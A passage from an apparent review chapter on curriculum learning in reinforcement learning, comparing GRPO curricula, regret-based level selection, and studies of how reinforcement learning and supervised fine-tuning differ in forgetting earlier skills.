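The test had only 50 problems and the comparison used one seed, which matters a great deal on this task. Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on Countdown using four seeds. They compared plain GRPO with the fixed easy-to-hard schedule from Parashar and colleagues and with an adaptive version of it. These are the average accuracies over four difficulty levels:

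| Seed | Plain GRPO | Fixed curriculum | Adaptive curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| 43 | 47.0% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| 44 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 25.1% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| Mean | 26.4% | 35.0% | 42.4% |

Changing only the seed moved plain GRPO's results by up to 39 points, so a 14-point drop in a single run is weak evidence against an adaptive curriculum. The models and algorithms differ, but Li's results probably vary with the seed too.

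The fixed curriculum's average advantage comes entirely from the two seeds on which plain GRPO collapsed. On the other two, plain GRPO averaged 45.1% and the fixed curriculum 43.2%. Splitting the seeds by plain GRPO's performance is a little unfair to the curriculum, because it picks out plain GRPO's lucky runs. Still, the curriculum helped mainly when direct training failed, as the cost calculation predicts.

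The adaptive version by Pant and colleagues did best on all four seeds. Every 100 steps, it tests the model on each difficulty level. It moves to harder problems sooner if the model is ahead of schedule, and it brings back a wider range of problems if accuracy on the easy ones has dropped. On seed 43, turning off the wider range cut average accuracy from 58.9% to 26.2%, well below the fixed curriculum's. This fits Li's view that rehearsal matters, but Pant and colleagues chose that seed after looking at the runs. When timed once, the adaptive run took 20% longer than plain GRPO, so a fair comparison would give plain GRPO some extra steps.

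### Measuring difficulty

A curriculum can also fail because its estimate of which environments are useful is wrong. Many automatic methods try to pick levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. They can't compute the best possible return in most environments, so they estimate regret from the agent's own predictions.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested several of these methods on simulated robots that navigate mazes with a laser range sensor. When four robots had to navigate at once, the methods did no better than training on random levels. To find out why, Rutherford and colleagues tested one trained agent on 2,500 single-robot levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. Two common estimates of regret rose with the agent's success rate, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.51,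 probably because a robot that sees only part of the maze predicts its own return poorly. Methods that use these estimates therefore spend much of their training on levels the agent has already mastered.

Exact regret did work well in the single-robot mazes when Rutherford and colleagues used only solvable levels, where they could approximate it closely as 1 − p. Without that restriction, the score did badly because it favoured levels that no agent could solve. An engineer who simply trains the agent on the levels it fails most often would have the same problem.

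Their own method scores levels by p(1 − p), as Li's curriculum did. At regular intervals it runs the agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest scores. It outperformed random sampling and the older methods in all four test domains, mostly by doing better on each agent's hardest levels. In the single-robot mazes, every method had a similar average success rate.

The same formula helped robots and may have hurt a language model. Rutherford and colleagues by default draw half of the training levels at random, which could help explain the difference because the agent keeps seeing levels it has already mastered. Nobody has tested this explanation.

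Searching for good levels also uses moves. With the default settings, the method tries 5,000 levels for 2,000 moves each, or 10 million moves, before every 50 updates. If each update uses 256 levels for 512 moves, those 50 updates take about 6.6 million moves of training. Rutherford and colleagues gave each method the same number of updates in the four-robot comparison, so the search moves were extra. The extra search is reasonable in their simulator, where playing a level takes far less time than updating the network, but it would be slow with real robots.

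Difficulty also changes as the agent learns. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tracked 1,495 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K collection while a language model trained on them with GRPO. At the start, the model solved 270 of them between 37.5% and 62.5% of the time, which the researchers classed as medium difficulty. Only 56 of those were still medium at the end. Most problems became easier, but the difficulty of over half noticeably reversed direction at least once.

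Li, Chen and Lu also trained models on the problems in a fixed order, from easiest to hardest for the untrained model. These difficulty labels became outdated during training. Late in one run, the success rate on the next 500 problems was 56%, compared with the 40% expected from the labels. The fixed order still reached an average accuracy of 65.2% over three seeds, slightly above the 64.4% for plain GRPO. The order may have remained useful because the ranking of the problems changed much less than their absolute difficulty, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and end.

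### One stage too many

Li, Chen and Lu then tried a curriculum that kept re-measuring difficulty. It trained only on problems within a certain range of success rates, and moved to a harder range once progress stalled. In the fourth of its five stages, the model trained on problems that it solved two to four times in eight attempts. In the fifth, it trained on those that it solved one to three times. They also tested a version that stayed with medium problems throughout:

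| Training | Accuracy, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, best checkpoint | 64.4% |
| Medium problems only, best checkpoint | 64.5% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order, best checkpoint | 65.2% |
| Staged curriculum, end of fourth stage | 65.9% |
| Staged curriculum, 100 updates into fifth stage | 64.1% |

The staged curriculum was slightly better than plain GRPO after four stages, but slightly worse after 100 updates of the fifth and hardest stage. The drop occurred with all three seeds.

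A lack of learning signal doesn't seem to explain the drop. The score p(1 − p) is 0.23 for a problem solved three times in eight and 0.19 for one solved twice, so the fifth stage still offered plenty of mixed results. Forgetting of easy problems doesn't fully explain it either. In the run that Li, Chen and Lu describe in detail, the model got worse at the kind of problem it was practising, with accuracy on a separate set of fifth-stage problems falling from 52% to 45% during that stage. Li, Chen and Lu do not identify the cause.

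The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. Li, Chen and Lu used test scores to pick the best checkpoints for the other methods, which favors those methods, but for the staged curriculum they chose the end of the fourth stage without looking at the test. But the staged curriculum has to generate eight answers to each problem to check whether the problem is in the right range, and it discards the problems that aren't. Counting only the updates that used some data leaves out this work.

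### When the target already contains easy cases

In many of these experiments, the target already mixes easy and hard problems. Direct training therefore includes easy problems from the start, and a curriculum can change only the order or proportions of the problems.

Tan, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit*, found that agents in this position progress from easy levels to hard ones without any help. They trained PPO agents on nine video games that generate a new level for each episode, with every kind of level equally likely. The agents first earned high scores on the easy levels, then gradually on harder ones. The training loss also shifted from easy levels to harder ones, and was highest on levels of moderate difficulty, where the agents' predictions were most often wrong.

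This natural curriculum can be wasteful. In the game Ninja, most of the moves came from hard levels for much of training, even while most of the loss came from easier ones. Tan and colleagues measure the mismatch as

E = Σ p_c · l_c / max l_c

where p_c is the share of moves from levels of type c, and l_c is the average loss per move there. Suppose that easy levels supply 20% of the moves with an average loss of 1, and hard levels supply 80% with an average loss of 0.1. Then E is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, meaning that the agent gets 28% of the loss that it would get if every move came from easy levels. Across the games, an automatic curriculum called prioritized level replay tended to help more where E was low. With so few games, this is only a hint about when a curriculum is worth trying, but an engineer can measure E during an ordinary training run.

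Removing one group of levels from training stopped the agent from making progress in Coinrun, Heist and Ninja. Removing a different group improved overall performance in Coinrun, Heist and Climber, even though the test still included the removed levels. Tan and colleagues suggest that those levels had been too hard to learn from.

In the game Leaper, the agent crosses lanes of road and water. The original game has equal numbers of each, from zero to three. When Tan and colleagues added six intermediate combinations, the loss began to shift towards the hardest levels after about 2 million steps. In the original game, it had not become concentrated there even after 25 million. Allowing all 16 combinations helped less than adding the six. A few well-chosen intermediate levels can therefore help more than a wide variety of levels, and an engineer can add them to the mixture without imposing any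 order.

Image classifiers also learn examples in a fairly consistent order when the examples are presented at random. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 networks to test whether imposing an order improves on random presentation. Their main test used 180 schedules for enlarging the training set, each run with easy images first, with hard images first, and in random order. For comparison, they ran standard training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three, and took the best group's average. This gave standard training as many chances of a lucky result as each kind of curriculum.

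Compared with this baseline, no order gave a statistically significant improvement. Random order did as well as easy-first, so any small benefit came from enlarging the training set gradually, not from the order of the images. Easy-first order helped when Wu and colleagues cut training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352, and when they gave some images wrong labels. These are supervised networks, which get a useful error signal from every image, so the result doesn't carry over to agents that rarely find a reward.

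Mordig and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with language models. They compared random sampling with four kinds of curriculum, including hard-to-easy ones, with the same number of updates for each. The tasks were two kinds of arithmetic problem and a logic puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth. No curriculum was consistently better or worse than random sampling, with either supervised training or reinforcement learning.

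One of their arithmetic tasks shows why the order may not have mattered. The Llama model with one billion parameters trained on problems with 2 to 10 quantities. These are its accuracies before and after training with GRPO:

| Quantities in the problem | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 59% | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 4% | 94% | 94% |
| 16 or more (not in training) | 0% | 53% | 52% |

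At first, the model could hardly solve the hardest training problems, but a random mixture also contained many it could solve. Those were enough for it to start learning, and the skill carried over to the harder problems. Training on the hardest problems alone might have been much slower, but Mordig and colleagues did not test that.

Order sometimes matters, even when the alternative is a mixture. In an experiment from *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of training tasks for language models, a model began a word task with three-letter words and moved to longer ones each time its performance passed 70%. It learned faster and ended with better results at every length than a model that trained on all lengths from the start. The curricula of Mordig and colleagues instead followed a fixed timetable, which might explain why their results were different. The two studies also used different tasks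 and models, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Specialists and generalists

If an engineer needs an agent that handles several environments, the alternative to a curriculum may be a separate specialist for each. Georgieva compared five specialists with one generalist, using the same simulated robot and three seeds for each. The generalist trained on all the terrains at once, in four phases with different proportions:

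| Task | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forward on flat ground | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Walking in every direction on flat ground | 96.5% | 92.3% |
| Rough ground | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Stairs | 100.0% | 64.2% |
| Gaps | 89.9% | 37.4% |

The generalist almost matched the specialists on flat and rough ground but was far behind on stairs and gaps. Conflict between the tasks may partly explain this. When one phase raised the share of stairs to 75%, success at walking in every direction on flat ground fell from about 99% to 80%, and a more balanced phase then raised it to 92%.

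But the generalist also had less practice on each terrain. Based on the planned length of each phase, it spent only about 15% of its training on gaps and 22% on stairs. Part of its shortfall therefore comes from spending training time on other terrains. It is hard to say how large that part is, because the generalist used four times as many parallel simulations as the specialists. In the first phase, stairs made up 15% of the training and the robot's success rate on them stayed at zero, so a small share of practice can be too little for the robot to start succeeding.

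The specialists were also tested on each other's tasks. The rough-ground specialist succeeded in 100% of episodes at walking forward on flat ground and 98% at walking there in every direction. The two flat-ground specialists usually fell over on rough ground. For a robot that has to handle both, training on rough ground alone would have been enough, and a separate stage on flat ground would have added training time with no obvious benefit.

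But a harder task doesn't always include the easier ones. The stairs specialist, which had only ever received commands to go forward, succeeded in fewer than 1% of episodes at walking in every direction, even on flat ground. Success depended on whether training had covered the movements the test required, which you can't tell from a ranking of terrains by difficulty.

Not all the specialists came from simple direct training. The stairs specialist started with stronger penalties for bad posture, which Georgieva relaxed during the first 35% of training, and the gap specialist started from a policy that could already walk. The generalist also had help, from a label for the type of terrain it was on. A robot in these tests could have used that label to switch between specialists instead, and avoided most of the losses on stairs and gaps.

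## Forgetting in large pretrained models trained with reinforcement learning

In the NetHack tests by Wołczyk and colleagues, plain fine-tuning with reinforcement learning destroyed most of what a pretrained network could do. Studies of much larger pretrained language models, however, have reported that reinforcement learning leaves old skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning on the same new task damages them. Results from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning preserves old skills only under some conditions, so engineers may still need to guard against forgetting when they train a large model through a curriculum one stage at a time.

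### The case that reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned maths, science questions or the use of software tools, and on a robot model that learned to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. A single supervised run with too high a learning rate would have made supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is.

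As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was maths. Using a larger model didn't prevent this loss. Of the supervised Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, none reached high accuracy on the science questions without losing old skills.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in other models. These are their results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters and a Qwen model with seven billion. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the new task, and the loss is the average fall on the other tasks, both in percentage points:

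| Model and new task | Supervised gain | Supervised loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

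Some of the forgetting after supervised training may be shallow. After supervised training on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. It seems more likely that the model had started to answer everything as if it were a puzzle than that two passes over number puzzles had erased everything it knew about conversation. But the damage goes beyond format. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

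Lai and colleagues reported the same advantage in 2025 for a model that takes images as well as text.

### Why a model's own answers might protect it

The usual explanation relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The result is zero if P and Q are identical, and large if answers that are common under P are improbable under Q. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result.

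Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. Before training, the model gives them probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. It will always be right if it stops answering C, however it splits the probability between A and B. If it scales up A and B in proportion, they get 86% and 14%. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, KL(new‖old), is then 0.36, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. If it instead trains only on examples with the answer B, B ends up with 100% and the divergence is 2.30.

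Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to the starting model because the model learns only from answers it generates itself, and most of the rewarded ones will be answers it was already likely to give. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the examples it is given, even if it would almost never have written them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, policy-gradient training ends at the policy closest to the starting one among those that are always right. They call this preference for nearby solutions "RL's Razor".

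The proof assumes that each update fits the rewarded answers almost perfectly, which ordinary small steps don't do. As in the earlier policy gradient formula, an answer's score changes in proportion to its probability, so A gains faster than B and would slowly take nearly all the probability. The divergence would then approach 0.51, which is more than the minimum but far less than the 2.30 that results from training on B.

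To test whether KL divergence predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network that could classify pictures of clothes and tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. Across about 500 runs per method, KL(old‖new) on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of method. Measures of how far the weights or activations had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

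In the most persuasive test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its old outputs, then used them for supervised training. That network forgot even less than the ones trained with reinforcement learning. So supervised training needn't cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its examples are close to what the model would have produced anyway.

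### The dispute over the cause

Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. agree that on-policy data is what protects old skills. Lai et al. offer a different explanation, which Shenfeld et al. describe as learning from wrong answers, while Chen et al. describe it as a side effect of one way of estimating how much better an answer is than average.

Both groups tested the alternative. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the science questions with four methods, using either on-policy or fixed data, each with and without wrong answers. The two on-policy methods preserved old skills better, and leaving out wrong answers made little difference. Chen and colleagues used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without GRPO's comparison between answers. In most cases, models trained with REINFORCE forgot roughly as little as those trained with GRPO. But on Countdown, REINFORCE raised the Llama model's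 accuracy by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, so the model may have forgotten little partly because it learned little.

The role of KL divergence is more disputed. It can be used as a penalty during training, which many versions of GRPO include to keep the model near its starting point, or measured afterwards. The penalty doesn't seem to explain the low forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language and robot models without it, and when Chen and colleagues removed it, the results were similar except for Llama models learning to follow instructions.

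KL divergence tracked forgetting less closely in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight line through the data would explain only about 27% of the variation. A small Llama model trained with GRPO on Countdown reached a divergence of 70.6 without losing old skills, while a small Qwen model lost 14 points with a divergence of 3.0 after supervised training on general knowledge. Divergences from different tasks may not be comparable, for instance because the answers differ in length.

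Another result from Chen and colleagues complicates the on-policy argument. Before training, they had each model answer the training questions five times, then used the right answers for supervised fine-tuning. The small Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge this way. In theory, this data is ideal, because a model's own right answers follow the distribution closest to the model among all those that are always right. Forgetting was mild or absent when they instead collected new answers at the start of each pass over the data.

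One plausible reason is that a fixed dataset holds only a few answers per question. A model that trains on them repeatedly can learn their exact wording and move far from the distribution they came from. New samples would expose it to more of that distribution. If so, a model's own data protects it from forgetting only while the data is reasonably recent, though the data may not need refreshing after every update.

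Chen and colleagues explain the protection with a simulation that represents old knowledge and the new task as two humps of probability on a line. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the methods differ in that supervised training uses samples from the target distribution, while reinforcement learning uses samples from the model itself. If the simulated model has only one hump, it has to leave the old knowledge to reach the new task, and reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than supervised training. If it has two, reinforcement learning moves the second hump to the new task and largely leaves the first alone, while supervised training takes probability from the first.

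Large pretrained models probably resemble the two-hump case. But in that case, reinforcement learning too began to cause forgetting when the second hump started further from its target.

### Five newer tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests were too easy. Lai and colleagues had used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. A model could therefore seem to retain a task when it had learned most of what the task required in pretraining.

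Luo and colleagues chose five image-based tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. They preferred tasks on which the untrained model did poorly and whose correct answers it found surprising. They then trained Qwen3-VL models on the five tasks in sequence. For the model with four billion parameters, the average accuracies were:

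| Method | Just after training on each task | After all five tasks | Average loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 28.1 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 13.6 points |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 8.2 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 17.7 points |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 3.0 points |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' own method. The last column can be calculated from the other two, since the model can't yet have forgotten the final task. The model clearly forgot earlier tasks when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It also got worse outside the five tasks, and its average on a set of older benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO.

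However, supervised fine-tuning caused about twice as much forgetting as GRPO and lowered the benchmark average to 44.9%. These results support the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but contradict the stronger claim that it causes hardly any.

These results also don't show that overlap with pretraining had hidden the forgetting in earlier tests. Luo and colleagues selected tasks that were recent, surprising and difficult, so any of these properties could explain the difference. A difficult task, for example, requires the model to learn more, which leaves more that it can later forget.

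### How much old-task divergence allows

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward a model can lose on an old task. The limit depends on the KL divergence between the old and new models on that task. The proof has four steps:

1. For a single question, let P and Q be the probabilities that the old and new models give to each complete answer. If rewards span a range of B, the average reward can't differ by more than B times the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers.
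2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL(P‖Q) / 2).
3. The limit still holds after averaging over questions, because the average of several square roots is never greater than the square root of their average.
4. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The divergence between complete answers is therefore the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the partial answers that the old model writes. For answers of H tokens with a mean divergence of D per token, the sum is H · D.

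Together, these steps give

lost reward ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

If answers are 1,000 tokens long and the reward is 0 or 1, then H = 1000 and B = 1. A mean divergence of 0.00001 per token allows a loss of up to 0.07, or seven percentage points of accuracy, and a mean divergence of 0.001 allows up to 0.71. Above 0.002, the limit is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

These are tiny changes. If every token were an even choice between two options, a divergence of 0.00001 would mean the new model chose one of them 50.2% of the time, and 0.001 would mean 52.2%. Many such changes only affect wording, so the actual loss can be much smaller than the limit. The formula is more useful for showing what has to stay small than for predicting how much a model will forget.

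### Why a penalty on new data gives no guarantee

The divergence in this formula is measured on old-task questions. The usual GRPO penalty measures divergence on new-task questions, so the penalty can stay low while the model's answers to old questions change.

In the earlier two-weight model, task A has the input (1, 0) and task B has (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0.8, −0.6) to the weights raises the output on A by 0.8 and leaves the output on B unchanged, so a penalty measured on B would stay at zero. Gradient descent on B alone would not take that step, so the example shows only that the penalty does not guarantee that the output on A is preserved. In a large network, most updates change the outputs on both tasks, in proportions that vary between pairs of tasks.

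This may be why KL on the new task predicted forgetting so well for Shenfeld and colleagues and less well for Chen and colleagues. In the test with digits and clothes, the old and new tasks were the same in every run, so a larger change on one could reliably accompany a larger change on the other. Chen and colleagues combined results from different tasks and models. (Luo and colleagues describe *RL's Razor* as crediting part of the protection to the usual penalty, although its language and robot models showed the protection without one.)

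The penalty also restricts changes the model needs to make to learn. In Luo and colleagues' smallest model, with two billion parameters, the penalty lowered average accuracy just after training from 55.9% to 48.8%, and final accuracy from 44.3% to 42.3%. They fairly conclude that the penalty doesn't reliably improve retention, but it did help the four-billion-parameter model, whose final accuracy rose by 3.7 points with almost no loss of learning.

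### Protecting the weights that moved

Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to limit how far the policy diverges on old tasks without keeping old data. For small changes in the weights, that divergence is approximately the Fisher-weighted penalty used in EWC. Calculating the Fisher information for a large model takes extra computation, so Luo and colleagues instead mark the weights that moved the most after each task. During later tasks, they add a penalty proportional to how far those weights move.

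The justification is that weights with high Fisher information tend to receive large gradients and so move further. But ranking weights by Fisher information matches ranking them by how far they move only if other influences on movement are similar across weights, which may not be true.

The experiments give some support to the substitute. Marking the weights that had moved most gave a final accuracy of 67.3%, while marking the same number at random gave 56.2%, almost the same as GSPO without protection. The form of the penalty also mattered. Penalising the square of the distance gave only 57.4%, possibly because a squared penalty is weak for small movements, which can add up across many weights.

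CPO's advantage was uneven. In the four-billion-parameter model, more than half of its lead over GSPO came from navigation, where CPO finished at 73.7% and GSPO at 43.2%. In the two-billion-parameter model, CPO lost an average of 14.4 points on earlier tasks, about the same as GRPO, and finished ahead mainly because it had learned more initially. In the eight-billion-parameter model, it lost only 2.2 points.

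### Twenty pairs of environments

Agents that act over many turns give a different picture. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen models with GRPO in five environments:

- In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description.
- In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
- In TextCraft, it makes items from ingredients, as in the game Minecraft.
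- In AlfWorld, it does household chores through text commands.
- In BabyAI, it moves around a grid to find and use objects.

They trained a seven-billion-parameter model in one environment until it stopped improving, then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. On average, the score in the first environment fell by only 2.0 points during training in the second:

| First environment | Score after its own training | Average change after a second environment | Worst change |
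|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 86.5 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | −0.9 | −3.2 |
| TextCraft | 80.9 | −5.9 | −9.3 |
| AlfWorld | 92.0 | −3.2 | −6.4 |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

This is far less than the near-total forgetting of the parking agents. Most of the changes are too small to interpret. TextCraft, for example, has 100 test tasks with eight attempts at each, so a score of 80 has a standard error of between 1.4 and 4 points. Scores would also vary between training runs, but Xi and colleagues report no results from repeated runs.

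After sequential training, the agent scored below the specialist for the second environment in 15 of the 20 pairs. Across all 20, it averaged 2.3 points lower. The worst result was in BabyAI after AlfWorld, where the agent scored 75.6 and the specialist 88.8. These results are less favourable than their summary that sequential training overall matches or exceeds training in the second environment alone. The overall shortfall could be mild negative transfer, or some of it could be chance.

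Xi and colleagues also trained agents through all five environments in several orders. The final results were comparable to those from mixed training, though forgetting was more noticeable in AlfWorld and SearchQA.

### Easy tasks before hard ones

Xi and colleagues tested an easy-to-hard curriculum within each environment as well. They split the tasks by how often the untrained seven-billion-parameter model solved them. These are the scores on all test tasks, easy and hard:

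| Environment | 3B, hard only | 3B, easy then hard | 7B, hard only | 7B, easy then hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 85.2 | 88.7 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| SearchQA | 35.3 | 38.5 | 46.9 | 44.8 |
| TextCraft | 72.3 | 76.3 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| AlfWorld | 93.8 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 93.6 |
| BabyAI | 86.0 | 89.3 | 86.5 | 90.2 |

For the model with three billion parameters, the curriculum beat training on hard tasks alone in all five environments, by an average of 2.9 points. For the larger model, the curriculum did worse in three of the five, and its average was only 0.2 points higher. Counting only the hard test tasks does not change the wins and losses.

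A larger model may need the easy tasks less because it already solves more of the hard ones, which would fit the earlier evidence on when curricula help. But the comparison doesn't settle this, because Xi and colleagues give no step budgets, and a model trained on two sets of tasks may have trained for about twice as long as one trained on a single set. Most of the differences are also small enough that they could be due to chance.

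The comparison of orders is fairer, since both schedules use the same two sets. Easy-then-hard did better than hard-then-easy in nine of ten cases, the exception being WebShop with the larger model. Training on the hard tasks did little damage to performance on the easy ones. In eight of ten cases, the model did better on easy test tasks after the hard stage than a model trained on easy tasks alone. The largest drop was 3.7 points, for the smaller model in TextCraft.

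### A shopping skill lost in a grid world

The study's largest losses were in skills that had never been trained with reinforcement learning. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 28.59 in WebShop before any reinforcement learning and 10.25 after training in BabyAI, a drop too large to be test noise.

However, a model that had already trained in WebShop kept its skill there, scoring 86.50 before training in BabyAI and 86.38 afterwards. Training in BabyAI thus erased most of the weak WebShop skill left over from pretraining but hardly affected a strong one. A backward-transfer score would miss the loss of pretrained skill because it covers only environments in which the agent has trained. The loss was also reversible. An agent that trained in BabyAI and then in WebShop reached 83.60 in WebShop, about three points below the WebShop specialist.

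Xi and colleagues blame the BabyAI interface, which gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. They argue that the agent comes to depend on the list and then fails to produce valid actions in other environments.

A student project later tested this explanation with the three-billion-parameter model. The students trained one version in BabyAI with the list at every step, and another with only a few fixed examples of how to write an action. Both improved by about the same amount. Training with the list didn't make the model more dependent on it. When the students removed the list at test time, the success rate of the model trained with it fell from 32% to 27%, while the untrained model's fell from 27% to 19%.

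Both trained models succeeded in about 1% of AlfWorld games, the same as the untrained model, and adding a list of actions didn't help. The students conclude that the models had learned to go straight to a visible object, which doesn't suit chores with several stages.

This is good evidence against a strong dependence on the list, but it doesn't explain the WebShop result. The students didn't test WebShop or the larger model, and they started with only one success in 80 AlfWorld games, so they couldn't have detected harm there. Xi and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model improved in WebShop after BabyAI training, from 15.30 to 28.36. Any explanation based on the interface therefore has to account for why the same interface harmed one model and helped the other.

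### Robots that remember

The strongest results for plain sequential training come from robot models. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained each model with GRPO on one simulated task after another, without returning to earlier tasks.

They updated the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

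W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold about 262,000 weights.

Hu and colleagues measured average forgetting of 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points on three sets of robot tasks, where a negative value means that performance on old tasks improved. Forgetting stayed below two points when they changed the camera, the lighting, the task order or the robot model. Final success rates on the three sets were 81%, 93% and 90%, between one and five points below mixed training. EWC also limited forgetting, but it interfered with learning, and its success rates were only 66%, 83% and 87%.

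They then removed each part of the recipe in turn, using the first set of tasks:

| Version | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning, LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 points |
| Small network instead of a large model | 13.1% | 11.4 points |
| All weights trained instead of LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 points |

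Reinforcement learning alone was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. The large model's success rate fell from about 57% before this training to 7% after it when all its weights were free to change. The small network's forgetting score looks moderate only because it never learned the new tasks well. Its success rate had started at about 67%, so it lost most of its pretrained ability, much like the NetHack agent.

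LoRA's low rank doesn't seem to explain why it protects against forgetting. At rank 512, LoRA changed the weights in about as many independent directions as full training did, yet lost only 0.6 points to forgetting. The total size of its changes, however, was about a tenth that of full training's. Full training usually needs a lower learning rate than LoRA, so if both runs used the same one, some of full training's collapse may have come from steps that were too large.

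Hu and colleagues also suggest why such small changes are enough for reinforcement learning. A reward for success or failure carries at most about one bit of information per episode, and the model trained on 50,000 episodes. An example answer carries information in every token or movement, so a model has much more to store in supervised training.

### What could reconcile the findings

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as little forgetting. Every direct comparison here, including the one by Luo and colleagues, found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, but they differ on how much forgetting remains with reinforcement learning.

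The number of tasks may explain some of the difference. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. trained each model on a single new task, while Luo et al. used five in a row, which gives small changes more time to add up. But Hu et al. also trained on sequences of tasks and found almost no forgetting.

Forgetting probably also depends on how much a task requires the model to change. Hu and colleagues' robot model could already do more than half of what they asked of it. Luo and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for their models, a situation similar to the simulation in which reinforcement learning caused forgetting once the target was far away. But a low starting score can't be the whole explanation, because Xi and colleagues' larger model went from 27 to 92 in AlfWorld and lost little of what it had learned in WebShop.

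Overlap between tasks could explain that exception. Each of Xi and colleagues' environments has its own commands and kinds of text, so the model can easily tell them apart. Luo and colleagues' tasks all involve answering a question about an image, but they require different kinds of reasoning and answers. Earlier results from smaller networks suggest that combining similar inputs with different outputs is especially harmful, though nobody has tested whether this explains the exception.

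The size of the weight updates is the best-supported factor, because Hu and colleagues changed it directly by removing LoRA, and the model collapsed. A more decisive experiment would train one model on Luo and colleagues' five tasks in sequence, once with LoRA and once with full training, tuning the learning rate separately for each and measuring the divergence on old tasks after every stage. If both divergence and forgetting stayed low with LoRA, the new tasks alone would not explain why Luo and colleagues' models forgot.

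## Ways to keep earlier skills during a curriculum

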